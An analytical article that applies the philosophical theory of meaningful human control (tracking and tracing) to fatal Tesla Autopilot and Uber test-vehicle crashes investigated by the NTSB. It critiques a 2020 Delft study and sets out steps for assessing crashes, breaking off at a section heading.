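# Retrospective analysis of meaningful human control in fatal automated driving crashes

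## Meaningful human control and crash investigation

Meaningful human control is a philosophical theory of when people remain in control of an automated system, and answerable for its behaviour, even if nobody is steering it directly. It began in the debate over autonomous weapons, and a group of philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands later developed it for cars. Four fatal crashes in the United States between 2016 and 2019 raise the question of whether anyone was in control. In each, a person sat in the driver's seat while software steered and set the speed, and that person did nothing to prevent the collision or acted too late.

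The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published an account of each crash:

- The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017): near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer that was crossing its path, and the car's driver died.
- The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019): in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and she died.
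- The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020): in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, a Tesla sport utility vehicle struck a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs the force of an impact, and its driver died.
- The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*: in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 struck a semitrailer, and the car's 50-year-old driver died.

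The three Teslas were running Autopilot, Tesla's package of features that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The Tempe vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own self-driving system.

### Operational control

Operational control, the most familiar kind of control over a car, is direct, moment-to-moment command of steering, braking and acceleration. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) takes the term from John Michon's 1985 model of driving, a standard one in traffic psychology. The model has three layers, each of which sets limits for the one below. Strategic planning, such as the choice of a route, is at the top, tactical manoeuvring, such as overtaking or merging, is in the middle, and operational control is at the bottom.

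The four crashes look simple if operational control is the only measure. The software had control, although the person in the seat could have taken it back with the wheel or a pedal. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic use a similar idea of control, in which one operator can directly steer the vehicle.

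Under Michon's full model, one could say that the driver was still in control because the car was carrying out her plan to get somewhere. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak, since a person who has only chosen the destination may not understand how the car is getting there. The model also treats people and computers as the same sort of controller, although only a person can bear responsibility for a mistake.

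### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted humans, not computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars agreed, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with cars as well as weapons in mind. Their introduction mentions a driver who died in 2016, apparently in the Williston crash, when his car, in autonomous mode, misidentified a white truck as part of the sky.

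They start from the premise that human presence is not enough for meaningful control. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop", but may lack the information or options to do anything useful. Even a person who can change the outcome may be unable to react well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

For a stricter notion of control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 explained moral responsibility as responsiveness to reasons. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it would respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go out and help a stranger but cannot make himself do it fails on responsiveness, while a victim of brainwashing fails on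 ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include machines and other people. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition. A system has to satisfy both to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the truth only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A good outcome in one case is therefore weak evidence of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

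A car on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, is an everyday example of tracking. The car slows when someone merges in front and speeds up when the lane clears. Its driver has reasons to want both, and the car's speed varies with those reasons. Now suppose the same car reaches standing water with no traffic ahead while its driver is reading a message. She has an excellent reason to slow down, but the car holds its speed, so tracking fails. Her inattention is part of that failure because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include the people, the road and the traffic rules in the system, along with the vehicle. If she had looked up and braked, the system as a whole would have responded to her reason, even though the sensors would have been no better at detecting water.

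The definition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of a driver, a designer or a legislator, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange them on a "proximity scale" by how closely they bear on a given action of the vehicle. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, though perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. They also accept that choosing which norms the system ought to follow is a moral decision, and that people who disagree about the norms may also disagree about whether the system satisfies tracking as a result. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same crash data without either making a factual error.

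Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is too incapacitated to be responsible at the moment of the collision, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. The theory extends this idea from one person's past choices to a chain of designers, managers and users.

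A driver meets the tracing condition if she has tried out her car's lane-keeping system, knows that it loses track of the lane where the markings have worn away, and accepts that she would be responsible for a collision there. Santoni de Sio and colleagues require practical skill in handling the system as well as knowledge of how it works.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate a failure of tracing with a carmaker and its customer. The company knows the limits of the technology and of the people who will use it, but shifts responsibility for accidents onto the driver through terms and conditions. The driver knows that she is responsible, but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over from it in time. Tracing fails because the company has the understanding and the driver has the sense of responsibility, but nobody has both.

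The original account of tracing is unclear on a point that matters for crashes, which is whether a person must actually have the relevant awareness or only be able to have it. The formal definition requires only that a person "is in the position to understand" the system and the moral reactions of others. Elsewhere in the same paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as possibly outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not actually perceive its actions as their own. A driver who owned a clear manual but never opened it could meet the first standard and fail the second.

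Both conditions can be met to a degree. Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, and they score tracing with a table called the evaluation cascade. A person can also have meaningful human control and still act wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason. By the same argument, a driver who knows that his cruise control ignores red lights, and lets it run one to save time, is in control of the car.

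### Partially automated cars and test vehicles

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important boundary for these crashes is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system drives while it is switched on, although at Level 3 the person must take over when prompted.

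Autopilot is partial automation, whereas Uber's system, according to the NTSB, performed all the driving tasks on routes the company had mapped in advance, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. The system was unfinished and Uber expected it to fail at times, so the company put a person in the driver's seat to supervise it and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB calls this person a "vehicle operator" in *Collision Between Vehicle* and a "safety driver" in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

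The two kinds of vehicle thus put rather similar demands on the person at the wheel, who had to watch a system that usually worked and intervene when it did not. But a Tesla owner is a customer using a product, while a safety driver works under an operating company (in Tempe, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group) that decides on the training, rules and supervision. More people in Tempe might therefore have satisfied the tracing condition, though they might also have assumed that somebody else did.

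### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only "significant events" on the roads (NTSB, *Who We Are and What We Do*). Each year it investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents, compared with about 60 accidents in rail, highway, marine and pipeline combined (NTSB, *The Investigative Process*). The four crashes are therefore selected cases, not a representative sample of how automated vehicles fail. The NTSB took up the Williston crash only after learning of it from another federal agency's investigation into a possible defect in the Tesla.

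An NTSB investigation begins by gathering facts from the scene, the vehicle's data, company records and interviews. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the investigator in charge may bring in as "parties" the organisations whose employees or products were involved, if they can supply technical staff. Representatives of claimants and insurers may not be parties. This arrangement gives the NTSB expertise it would otherwise lack, and also lets a company with a stake in the outcome help establish the facts. Groups of specialists write up their parts of the evidence in separate documents, which for Tempe include the NTSB's 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*. Staff then analyse the evidence and draft a report, which is either adopted by the Board members at a public meeting or approved by an office director under delegated authority. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, and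 the Tempe investigation took 20.

A full NTSB report separates facts from judgements. The Tempe report presents factual information, then analysis, then conclusions, which consist of findings and a probable cause. The 19 findings are individual statements, some of which rule out factors such as a mechanical fault in the vehicle. The probable cause is a single formal statement of what caused the crash, followed by contributing factors. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The report ends with six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state, an association of motor vehicle administrators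 and Uber.

"Probable cause" has a different meaning here than in criminal law and is not an accusation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NTSB does not investigate accidents to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame." A federal statute also keeps the Board's reports on an accident out of civil suits for damages arising from it. The Board listed the operator in Tempe first in its statement of probable cause but did not find her legally or morally at fault.

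### Preventing a crash and answering for it

NTSB investigators look for what would have prevented a crash, which can include the actions of people who had no influence over the automated vehicle. The NTSB listed the pedestrian among the contributing factors in Tempe, and it began its statement of probable cause in Williston with the truck driver, who had failed to yield. Assessors of meaningful human control look for people who were able to control the system and answer for it. Neither the pedestrian nor the truck driver meets that description, though their safety was among the reasons the vehicle should have responded to.

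The two inquiries can also differ over the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB found that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This finding is about prevention, and it can be true even of an operator who did not understand the system's limits or who had a monitoring task that people are known to do badly. The Board examined the difficulty of monitoring, and the company's part in it, to explain the crash. In tracing, the same facts bear on whether the operator, or anyone else at Uber, was in a position to exercise control.

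The NTSB also investigates after a collision, whereas the tracing condition can fail on many trips without one, because it concerns what people understand and take responsibility for.

Some agreement between the two approaches would still be unsurprising. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to ensure that there are always people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not merely to find someone to blame afterwards. If they are right that such people help prevent harm, the absence of one is a likely cause of crashes, and an investigator looking for causes should tend to find it. Neither approach determines legal liability. The NTSB leaves it to others, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues say their theory does not cover exactly how much legal or moral responsibility a person bears.

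## A 2020 assessment of three crashes

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied tracking and tracing to the Williston and Tempe crashes and a third collision in California. In the third, a Tesla hit a parked police car, and the Tesla's driver had minor injuries. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had helped to develop the theory, and the other four authors were transport researchers at Delft.

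The 2020 assessment aimed mainly to show that partially automated cars, as companies were then selling and testing them, had a gap in their chain of control, rather than to explain the three collisions. It used the crashes as a proxy for such cars in general. It also reached a verdict on each crash, which depends on what the researchers knew about that crash.

### The evidence

For the Williston crash, Calvert and colleagues relied on Tesla's owner's manual and a summary from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The summary, *ODI Resume* (2017), closed an investigation into whether Autopilot or the car's automatic emergency braking was defective. The NTSB published a much fuller report on the crash that year, but it is not in the article's reference list.

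For Tempe, they used the NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* (2018). It opens with a warning that investigators may correct its contents, and it gives no probable cause. The final report came out shortly before the article appeared in January 2020.

The police car collision happened in Laguna Beach on 29 May 2018. No official report on it existed, so Calvert and colleagues used police statements in the press. Shepardson (2018), in *Tesla hits parked California police vehicle; driver blames 'Autopilot'*, reported for Reuters that the driver had told investigators the car was in Autopilot mode. The Associated Press's *Tesla In Autopilot Mode Crashes Into Police Car In Laguna Beach* (2018) attributes the same claim to "authorities". Calvert and colleagues' summary of the crash lists the automation's performance, the driver's state and the driver's actions as "unknown". It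 gives one possible cause, marked as unconfirmed, which is that the car was following unclear road markings. They had too little information to assess either condition, and this third case adds almost nothing to the other two.

### The argument

Calvert and colleagues first ask who had operational control. None of the three drivers was using the pedals or putting significant force on the wheel, so the software was moving each vehicle. They say this is true by definition because all three vehicles "may be classified" as Level 2. That classification suits Autopilot but not Uber's system, which performed all the driving tasks, though the software was steering in either case.

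Since the drivers were not in operational control, the next question is whether the "complete vehicle-driver system" satisfied tracking. People have moral, social and legal reasons to want a vehicle to brake or swerve if it is about to hit something. None of the three vehicles braked suitably. Calvert and colleagues attribute each failure to a different cause, but conclude that tracking failed in all three cases because the system did not act on those reasons.

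Calvert and colleagues then assess the two parts of tracing separately, beginning with whether the drivers understood the system and had the skill to use it. They admit that it is unclear how well trained or informed the drivers were, and rely instead on psychological research showing that people who only have to monitor a system become less aware of their surroundings, react more slowly, and often cannot take back control properly in an emergency. Given this research, and because no driver avoided the collision, they think it "highly doubtful" that the drivers could appreciate the system's abilities or their own. Drivers should find it easier to meet the second part, which is to recognise that a lapse could be dangerous and that others may hold them responsible. But tracing requires both parts, so Calvert and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not satisfy it.

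That leaves the people who designed and built the automation, whom Calvert and colleagues call "arguably the only ones left". Calvert and colleagues judge that these designers understand the system, because the manufacturers warn that their vehicles cannot cope with all circumstances and need a driver to watch them. But they judge that the designers fail on responsibility, because many companies have used disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences. This resembles Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of the carmaker and its customer. Calvert and colleagues add that this applies mainly to American-style legal systems. In many European countries, public authorities approve vehicle designs, so they might also be candidates for tracing.

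A table in the article sets out the result for an emergency in a car with low-level automation. In slightly rearranged form, it looks like this:

| | Driver | Automation | Designers | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | No, then yes (?) | Yes | – | Automation, then driver (?) |
| Tracking | No | – | No | Nobody |
| Tracing | No | – | No | Nobody |

In the first row, either the automation or the driver always has control, so an analyst who looked only at operational control would see no gap. However, the automation can hand control to the driver whether or not she is ready, and the question marks indicate doubt that she can use it. In the other two rows, no human satisfies either condition, and the original table has "GAP!!!" in the last column. Calvert and colleagues extend the conclusion to all vehicles at Levels 1 to 3, because these vehicles divide the work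 between driver and machine in the same way. Their abstract uses a weaker phrase, a "potential discrepancy" in control.

### Whether the vehicles failed tracking

Calvert and colleagues write that the systems "might in some sense have satisfied the tracking condition for the driver", but their table says "no". They do not explain which sense they mean. Perhaps each car was still carrying out its driver's plan. In Williston, according to NHTSA, the driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise control's set speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before impact. A car that keeps to a chosen speed responds to one of its driver's reasons, but not to his far stronger reason to avoid hitting a truck. The table's yes-or-no entries cannot show this partial response, even though the same group treats control as a matter of degree.

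The discrepancy does not change the verdict, because failing the tracing condition is enough to support it. It matters more for understanding what went wrong.

The description of Tempe has a more serious problem. Calvert and colleagues write that "a false-positive was reported", meaning that the software detected the pedestrian but categorised her as an anomaly and ignored her. The source they cite, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, does not contain this claim. According to the report, the sensors registered her about six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that emergency braking was necessary. The vehicle did not brake because Uber had disabled emergency braking while the vehicle was under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, and relied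 on the operator to intervene. The system had no means of alerting the operator. Calvert and colleagues include the disabled braking in their summary of the crash, which is inconsistent with their text.

According to the preliminary report, the software reached the right conclusion, though very late, but a decision by people at Uber kept it from acting. If the software had instead dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm, that would have been a failure of perception. The people at Uber wanted to avoid erratic braking, and the vehicle responded to that reason but not to the much weightier reason not to kill someone. The article's "no" for tracking the designers' reasons is therefore too simple for Tempe, and the article doesn't argue for it separately. An assessor using the preliminary report would also want to know who made the decision and what they understood about its risks, which are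 questions about tracing.

Calvert and colleagues make a similar mistake about Williston when they write that "an impaired sensor appeared to cause problems". NHTSA found no defect. The emergency braking systems of the time were meant for rear-end collisions, and engineers did not expect them to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. NHTSA also ran crossing-path tests on a track with a Tesla and a comparable Mercedes, and neither car responded effectively to the artificial vehicle.

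The correct account better supports the claim that tracking failed, because tracking concerns how a system would behave across situations. A car that generally does not brake for crossing traffic will fail to respond to its driver's reasons in a whole class of situations, whereas a faulty sensor might have caused only one failure.

### Whether the drivers failed tracing

The article's only evidence that these particular drivers lacked understanding is their failure to act in time. Its argument depends on research about drivers in general. If that research is enough, every driver of a Level 2 car fails tracing on every trip, including those that end safely. Calvert and colleagues seem willing to accept this, since they extend their conclusion to all such vehicles. But then the crashes add no support to this part of the argument, and an assessor could not distinguish a driver who had carefully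 learned the system's limits from one who had never thought about them.

The argument also moves rather quickly from poor ability to poor understanding. A person might know how badly people monitor automation and still be bad at it herself. Calvert and colleagues do not discuss responsibility that traces back to an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's does, but a driver who knows that his attention will drift and switches on Autopilot anyway seems to be in a similar position.

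They could reply that almost everyone knows how alcohol affects driving, while few drivers know how an hour of monitoring affects their attention. This seems plausible, but the verdict would then depend on what the driver knew, and an assessor would need evidence about the driver's training, past experience with the system and exposure to warnings.

The preliminary Tempe report already contained a little evidence about the operator's situation. The vehicle had been under computer control for 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. A camera showed the operator glancing down several times before the crash. Besides watching the road, she had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and tag events for later review. She told investigators that she had been looking at that screen, but the NTSB later concluded that her phone had distracted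 her. Calvert and colleagues describe her simply as "distracted". They also say she braked just before the collision, but according to the preliminary report she took hold of the steering wheel in the last second and braked only after the impact.

### The missing operating company

The operator's second task is a reason to look at the operating company. People at Uber decided that the person supervising the vehicle should also watch a screen, and they decided how to train operators and check on them. Calvert and colleagues consider the driver and the designers, but not the people who made these decisions.

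Although Uber both designed the system and ran the vehicles, a verdict on its designers does not necessarily cover the whole company. The people who manage safety drivers may not be the people who write the software, and they may understand different things. The evidence against the designers is also hard to apply to those managers. It consists of disclaimers, and the only document Calvert and colleagues cite at this step is Tesla's owner's manual. A carmaker's warnings to its customers are very weak evidence of whether managers at Uber felt responsible for an employee's work. Even at Tesla, engineers might have recognised a moral responsibility that the company's lawyers would never have put in writing.

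This omission matters because tracing requires only one suitable person. To show that it failed, an assessor has to rule out everyone with a role in the system's design or use. Calvert and colleagues assess two groups, and mention approval authorities without assessing them. If one manager at Uber had understood both the software and the limits of human monitoring, and had accepted responsibility for the result, the Tempe vehicle would have satisfied tracing under their definition. There may have been no such person, but Calvert and colleagues do not show that.

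### What a crash can prove

Near the end of the article, Calvert and colleagues concede that an accident "does not have to indicate a loss of control", and that human drivers might not have prevented these collisions even if they had been in control. This is surely right, since a person in full control of a car can still crash. But it weakens their argument, because they infer the failure of tracking from the vehicles not braking, and part of the drivers' failure from the drivers not swerving or braking in time. The argument therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as NHTSA's track tests or records of what people knew before the trip.

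A control gap is also hard to define. Calvert and colleagues say one occurs when the vehicle cannot do its task and the driver lacks the capacity to intervene. NHTSA calculated that the trailer in Williston should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, so an attentive driver would have had some time to react. Whether there was a gap depends on whether "capacity" means what a person could do with full attention or what people can realistically do after a period of monitoring.

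The article assumes the realistic standard, and this is its most persuasive idea, because telling someone to be in control does not make them able to be. A critic could apply the stricter standard and conclude that the Williston driver was able to intervene but did not. The theory has no rule for choosing between the two standards, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same seven seconds.

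### Later claims about real crashes

Members of the group have since described the crash evidence in stronger terms. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) write that fatal and serious accidents have already happened "due to gaps in control". They say that the 2020 article and two works by other researchers "unambiguously show" that meaningful control is sometimes absent in emergencies. The 2020 article similarly concluded that meaningful control "does not always exist in emergency circumstances", but it also called the gap "potential" and acknowledged that an accident need not indicate a loss of control.

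The 2023 chapter does not supply the missing crash analysis. Its three cases concern video games on Tesla's dashboard screens, training for drivers of automated cars, and vehicles that learn from experience. It reports no known accident resulting from the video games. In discussing vehicles that learn, it briefly mentions systems that misidentified a crossing truck and concludes that tracking failed, but it does not analyze a particular collision. The chapter does cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from automation. The seven seconds in Williston fall well within that range, so some drivers might have taken over in time and others might not have. The Williston driver also got no warning from his car's emergency braking system.

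*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) states that current practice falls short of meaningful human control, and that this "has already led to accidents". It does not analyse a crash or cite the 2020 study. It draws on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers often misunderstand their monitoring role, that systems lack backups for human failure, and that the division of responsibility between driver and automation is unclear. Their agreement is reasonable evidence of what worries people in the field, but it does not show what caused any accident.

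In 2020, Calvert and colleagues considered manufacturers "very clear" about where their systems would work, and used the manufacturers' statements as proof that designers understood the limits. Participants in the later workshop concluded instead that manufacturers often overstate what their systems can do and communicate the limits poorly. Both claims can be true if companies put accurate warnings in the manual and exaggerate elsewhere. But a driver who has seen both messages may well misunderstand the system, and an assessor would have to look beyond the manual to find that out.

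Calvert and Zgonnikov also acknowledge that people can recognise these problems without considering meaningful human control. They think the theory helps identify the problems and suggests how to address them, and that no other approach covers technical, behavioural and social questions as fully. They do not test this against another method.

### No published scores

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that numerically scores a fatal crash for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues apply their evaluation cascade to engineering use cases. Others have applied the theory to drivers' experiences and vehicle design. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) studied how Tesla users perceive partial automation. The researchers count tracking as satisfied if the car's behaviour fits the driver's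 reasons at every level, from obeying regulations to changing lanes smoothly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses Autopilot and Waymo's driverless cars as case studies, and contrasts Autopilot's driver warnings with Waymo's remote monitoring.

The most recent evaluation, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), took place in a driving simulator. Participants overtook other vehicles on a two-lane road, in safety-critical situations, under two ways of sharing control with the car. The researchers compared the participants' measured behaviour with their reports of how much control they had. The drivers in the three Tesla crashes died, so an assessor can only infer what they understood from the records they left behind.

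## Preparing a crash for assessment

Before scoring a crash, an assessor has to decide what the system is, who was involved, which reasons count, how far back to look and which documents to use as evidence. Any of these decisions can change the verdict. The 2020 assessment does not comment on most of them, including the decision to leave out the operating company. If an assessor writes the decisions down first, other people can repeat the assessment or see where they would have decided differently.

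### The boundary of the system

The narrowest reasonable system is the car and its driver. Investigators usually have good data on both, and the assessor can reach a verdict without knowing about a company's internal affairs. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a simulator study, uses a similar boundary. It examines only the driver, although it accepts that control could be spread among the government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. That is sensible in an experiment about how much control drivers feel they have.

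The narrow boundary works less well for a fatal crash. Tracing fails only if nobody involved in the system's design or use satisfies it, so an assessor who considers only the driver has nearly decided the result in advance. The narrow boundary also departs from the theory, which counts the road and the traffic rules as parts of the system. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, add pedestrians and cyclists, and ask who should control which part of this system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians could still be under meaningful human control if separate lanes kept it away from them. On that view, the assessment should include the road in Tempe, because Uber had mapped its test routes in advance and pedestrians could cross this one.

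With a wide boundary, almost anything can seem relevant. Widening the boundary also makes the tracing condition easier to satisfy, because each added person is another candidate for tracing. But each person may also bring reasons that the vehicle should have tracked, which would make the tracking condition harder to satisfy. An assessor who widens the boundary for only one condition therefore biases the result.

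A workable compromise is to use one boundary for both conditions and include anything that could have changed how the vehicle behaved or how someone supervised it. For Tempe, the boundary would include the operator, Uber's engineers and managers, the state authorities that allowed the testing, the road and the pedestrian. For the Tesla crashes, it would include the owner, the carmaker, the regulators, the road and whatever the car hit.

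### The agents

The assessor needs a tracking list of people whose reasons the vehicle should have responded to, and a tracing list of people who might satisfy the tracing condition. In the Tempe crash, the operator belongs on both lists and the pedestrian only on the tracking list.

The tracking list can include organisations, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company, society or state may control a system. But tracing requires at least one individual human being, so "Uber" is not an adequate entry on the tracing list. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, mentions the candidates people discussed after the Tempe crash: the vehicle's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who approved such vehicles for public roads, and Uber itself. An assessor would have to divide some of these further, for instance by listing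 Uber's software writers separately from the people who trained its operators. Records often identify a role but contain little about the person who held it. The assessor can then list the role and mark the person's understanding as unknown.

The assessor should also note, beside each name or role, what information the person had and what options they had. Kozlovski points out that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or an engineer as the responsible person would not achieve tracing, because that person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act. Mecacci and colleagues similarly hold that a driver or pedestrian who had no fair opportunity to meet an obligation is less to blame for an accident.

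### One braking decision on the proximity scale

The next step is to list the reasons using the theory's proximity scale. The scale comes from the philosophy of action, where writers such as Michael Bratman and Alfred Mele distinguish proximal intentions, which concern the present moment, from distal ones, which are usually parts of longer plans. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put all of these on one continuous scale and use it to explain the behaviour of whole systems as well as individual people.

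A reason is more proximal the closer it is in time to the behaviour and the simpler it is. Complex, distal reasons affect the behaviour only through more proximal ones. For example, a driver can carry out a plan to get home only by steering, braking and so on. Only the relative order of reasons matters. If someone on Earth wants to steer a Mars rover away from a crater, the rover responds about 14 minutes late, but that intention is still more proximal than the purpose of the mission.

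Suppose the decision is whether the test vehicle in Tempe should brake for the person ahead. The reasons that bear on it might run as follows:

| Position | Reason | Who would typically hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | Press the brake now | Operator |
| | Finish the test route without a collision | Operator |
| | Avoid needless braking during tests | Uber's engineers and managers |
| | Follow the traffic laws that protect pedestrians | Legislators and public authorities |
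| Most distal | Protect human life | Society |

In their 2023 chapter, Calvert and colleagues extend the scale to the vehicle and the infrastructure, where people have built their reasons into software, vehicle standards and road design. They admit that the exact position of some items on it is debatable, but don't think it is critical.

The scale helps an assessor find reasons they might otherwise miss. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that the Tesla in the 2016 crash responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to leave the driving to the car and to arrive safely, and these two intentions conflicted. The car could not avoid the truck by itself. They argue that it was also unable to recognise that the driver was not going to intervene, and to slow to a stop in the emergency lane. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic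 AI* (2026) draws the same general lesson from Mecacci's work, that a car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons while failing to respond to distal ones.

However, a reason's position on the scale does not indicate its importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose, as an example of a design policy, that a car should respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their illustration, a tired driver tries to drive past an accident, but his car pulls over and makes him help because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

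The same rule gives an awkward result in Tempe. The pedestrian's wish to cross the road unharmed is simple and immediate, so it sits near the proximal end of the scale, and Uber's more distal policy on braking would override it. If the assessor instead enters her interest as a traffic law or as the value of human life, it becomes more distal than the policy and overrides it, even though the facts of the crash are the same. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules are possible, so this does not refute the scale, but the assessor has to decide how much each reason weighs separately from its position.

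### Whose reasons count

Uber had disabled the test vehicle's emergency braking, so the vehicle tracked the designers' wish to avoid needless braking but not the pedestrian's interest in not being hit. An assessor who lists only the designers' wish will therefore miss the tracking failure.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave the choice open, because a system may respond to the reasons of people other than its operator. Which reasons are relevant also depends on the setting, since a weapon, unlike a car, has to respond to the laws of armed conflict. Finally, they want to separate whether a system is under control from whether it is good. When a commander in their example knowingly launches an unlawful attack, the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to his reasons, even though they are the wrong ones.

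The same argument is weak for Tempe, where it would put the vehicle under the control of whoever chose the braking policy. The commander wanted the attack, but there is no sign that anyone at Uber wanted the vehicle to hit a pedestrian. The company relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, so its people presumably wanted the vehicle to stop for someone in its path. If the assessor lists all of the designers' reasons and not just one, the vehicle's behavior did not fit those reasons either.

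The general objection remains that an assessor who decides which reasons are relevant can choose the verdict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn of a similar danger in design, where a vague notion of relevance could lead to arbitrary and morally problematic choices. They offer the proximity scale as a more objective framework. But the scale only orders the candidate reasons, and they concede that it doesn't settle which ones a system should track. Kozlovski adds that even an agreed list of reasons, once weighed, may not favour a single course of action. This may be true of how readily a test vehicle should brake for an object it cannot classify.

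Veluwenkamp (2022) offers a way to narrow the choice by distinguishing motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that move a person to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the theories of responsibility it is based on do. A drug addict acts on a strong motive but lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

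On this reading, an assessor cannot give a vehicle a passing assessment merely because someone wanted it to behave as it did. The wish to avoid needless braking counts only to the extent that needless braking is dangerous or otherwise bad, and it must then be weighed against the fact that a person is in the way. The reading also helps when a driver has died and nobody can recover his motives, because the truck across his path was a reason to brake whatever he was thinking.

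However, it creates a difficulty for the theory. A reason is agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances, and many consequentialists think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If so, the woman in the road was as much a reason for the engineer as for the operator, and tracking cannot reveal which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many ethical theories. They can return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the tracking condition. Or they can use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.

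His preferred option suits crashes well because an assessor can ask whether the vehicle responded to good reasons without first deciding whose reasons they were. Any defensible list of reasons for these four crashes will include the reason not to hit what was ahead. People will still disagree about how to weigh the reasons, such as how many false alarms to accept to avoid one collision. The assessor can at least settle the list before scoring, score again with a rival list, and report whether the verdict changes.

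*CARE Drive* (2026) presents a method for assessing tracking in vision language models, which process both images and text, when they make decisions for automated cars. It tests whether a model's decisions respond systematically to explicitly stated human reasons. A crash happens only once, so an assessor has to look for comparable evidence in test-track trials and design records.

### The time window

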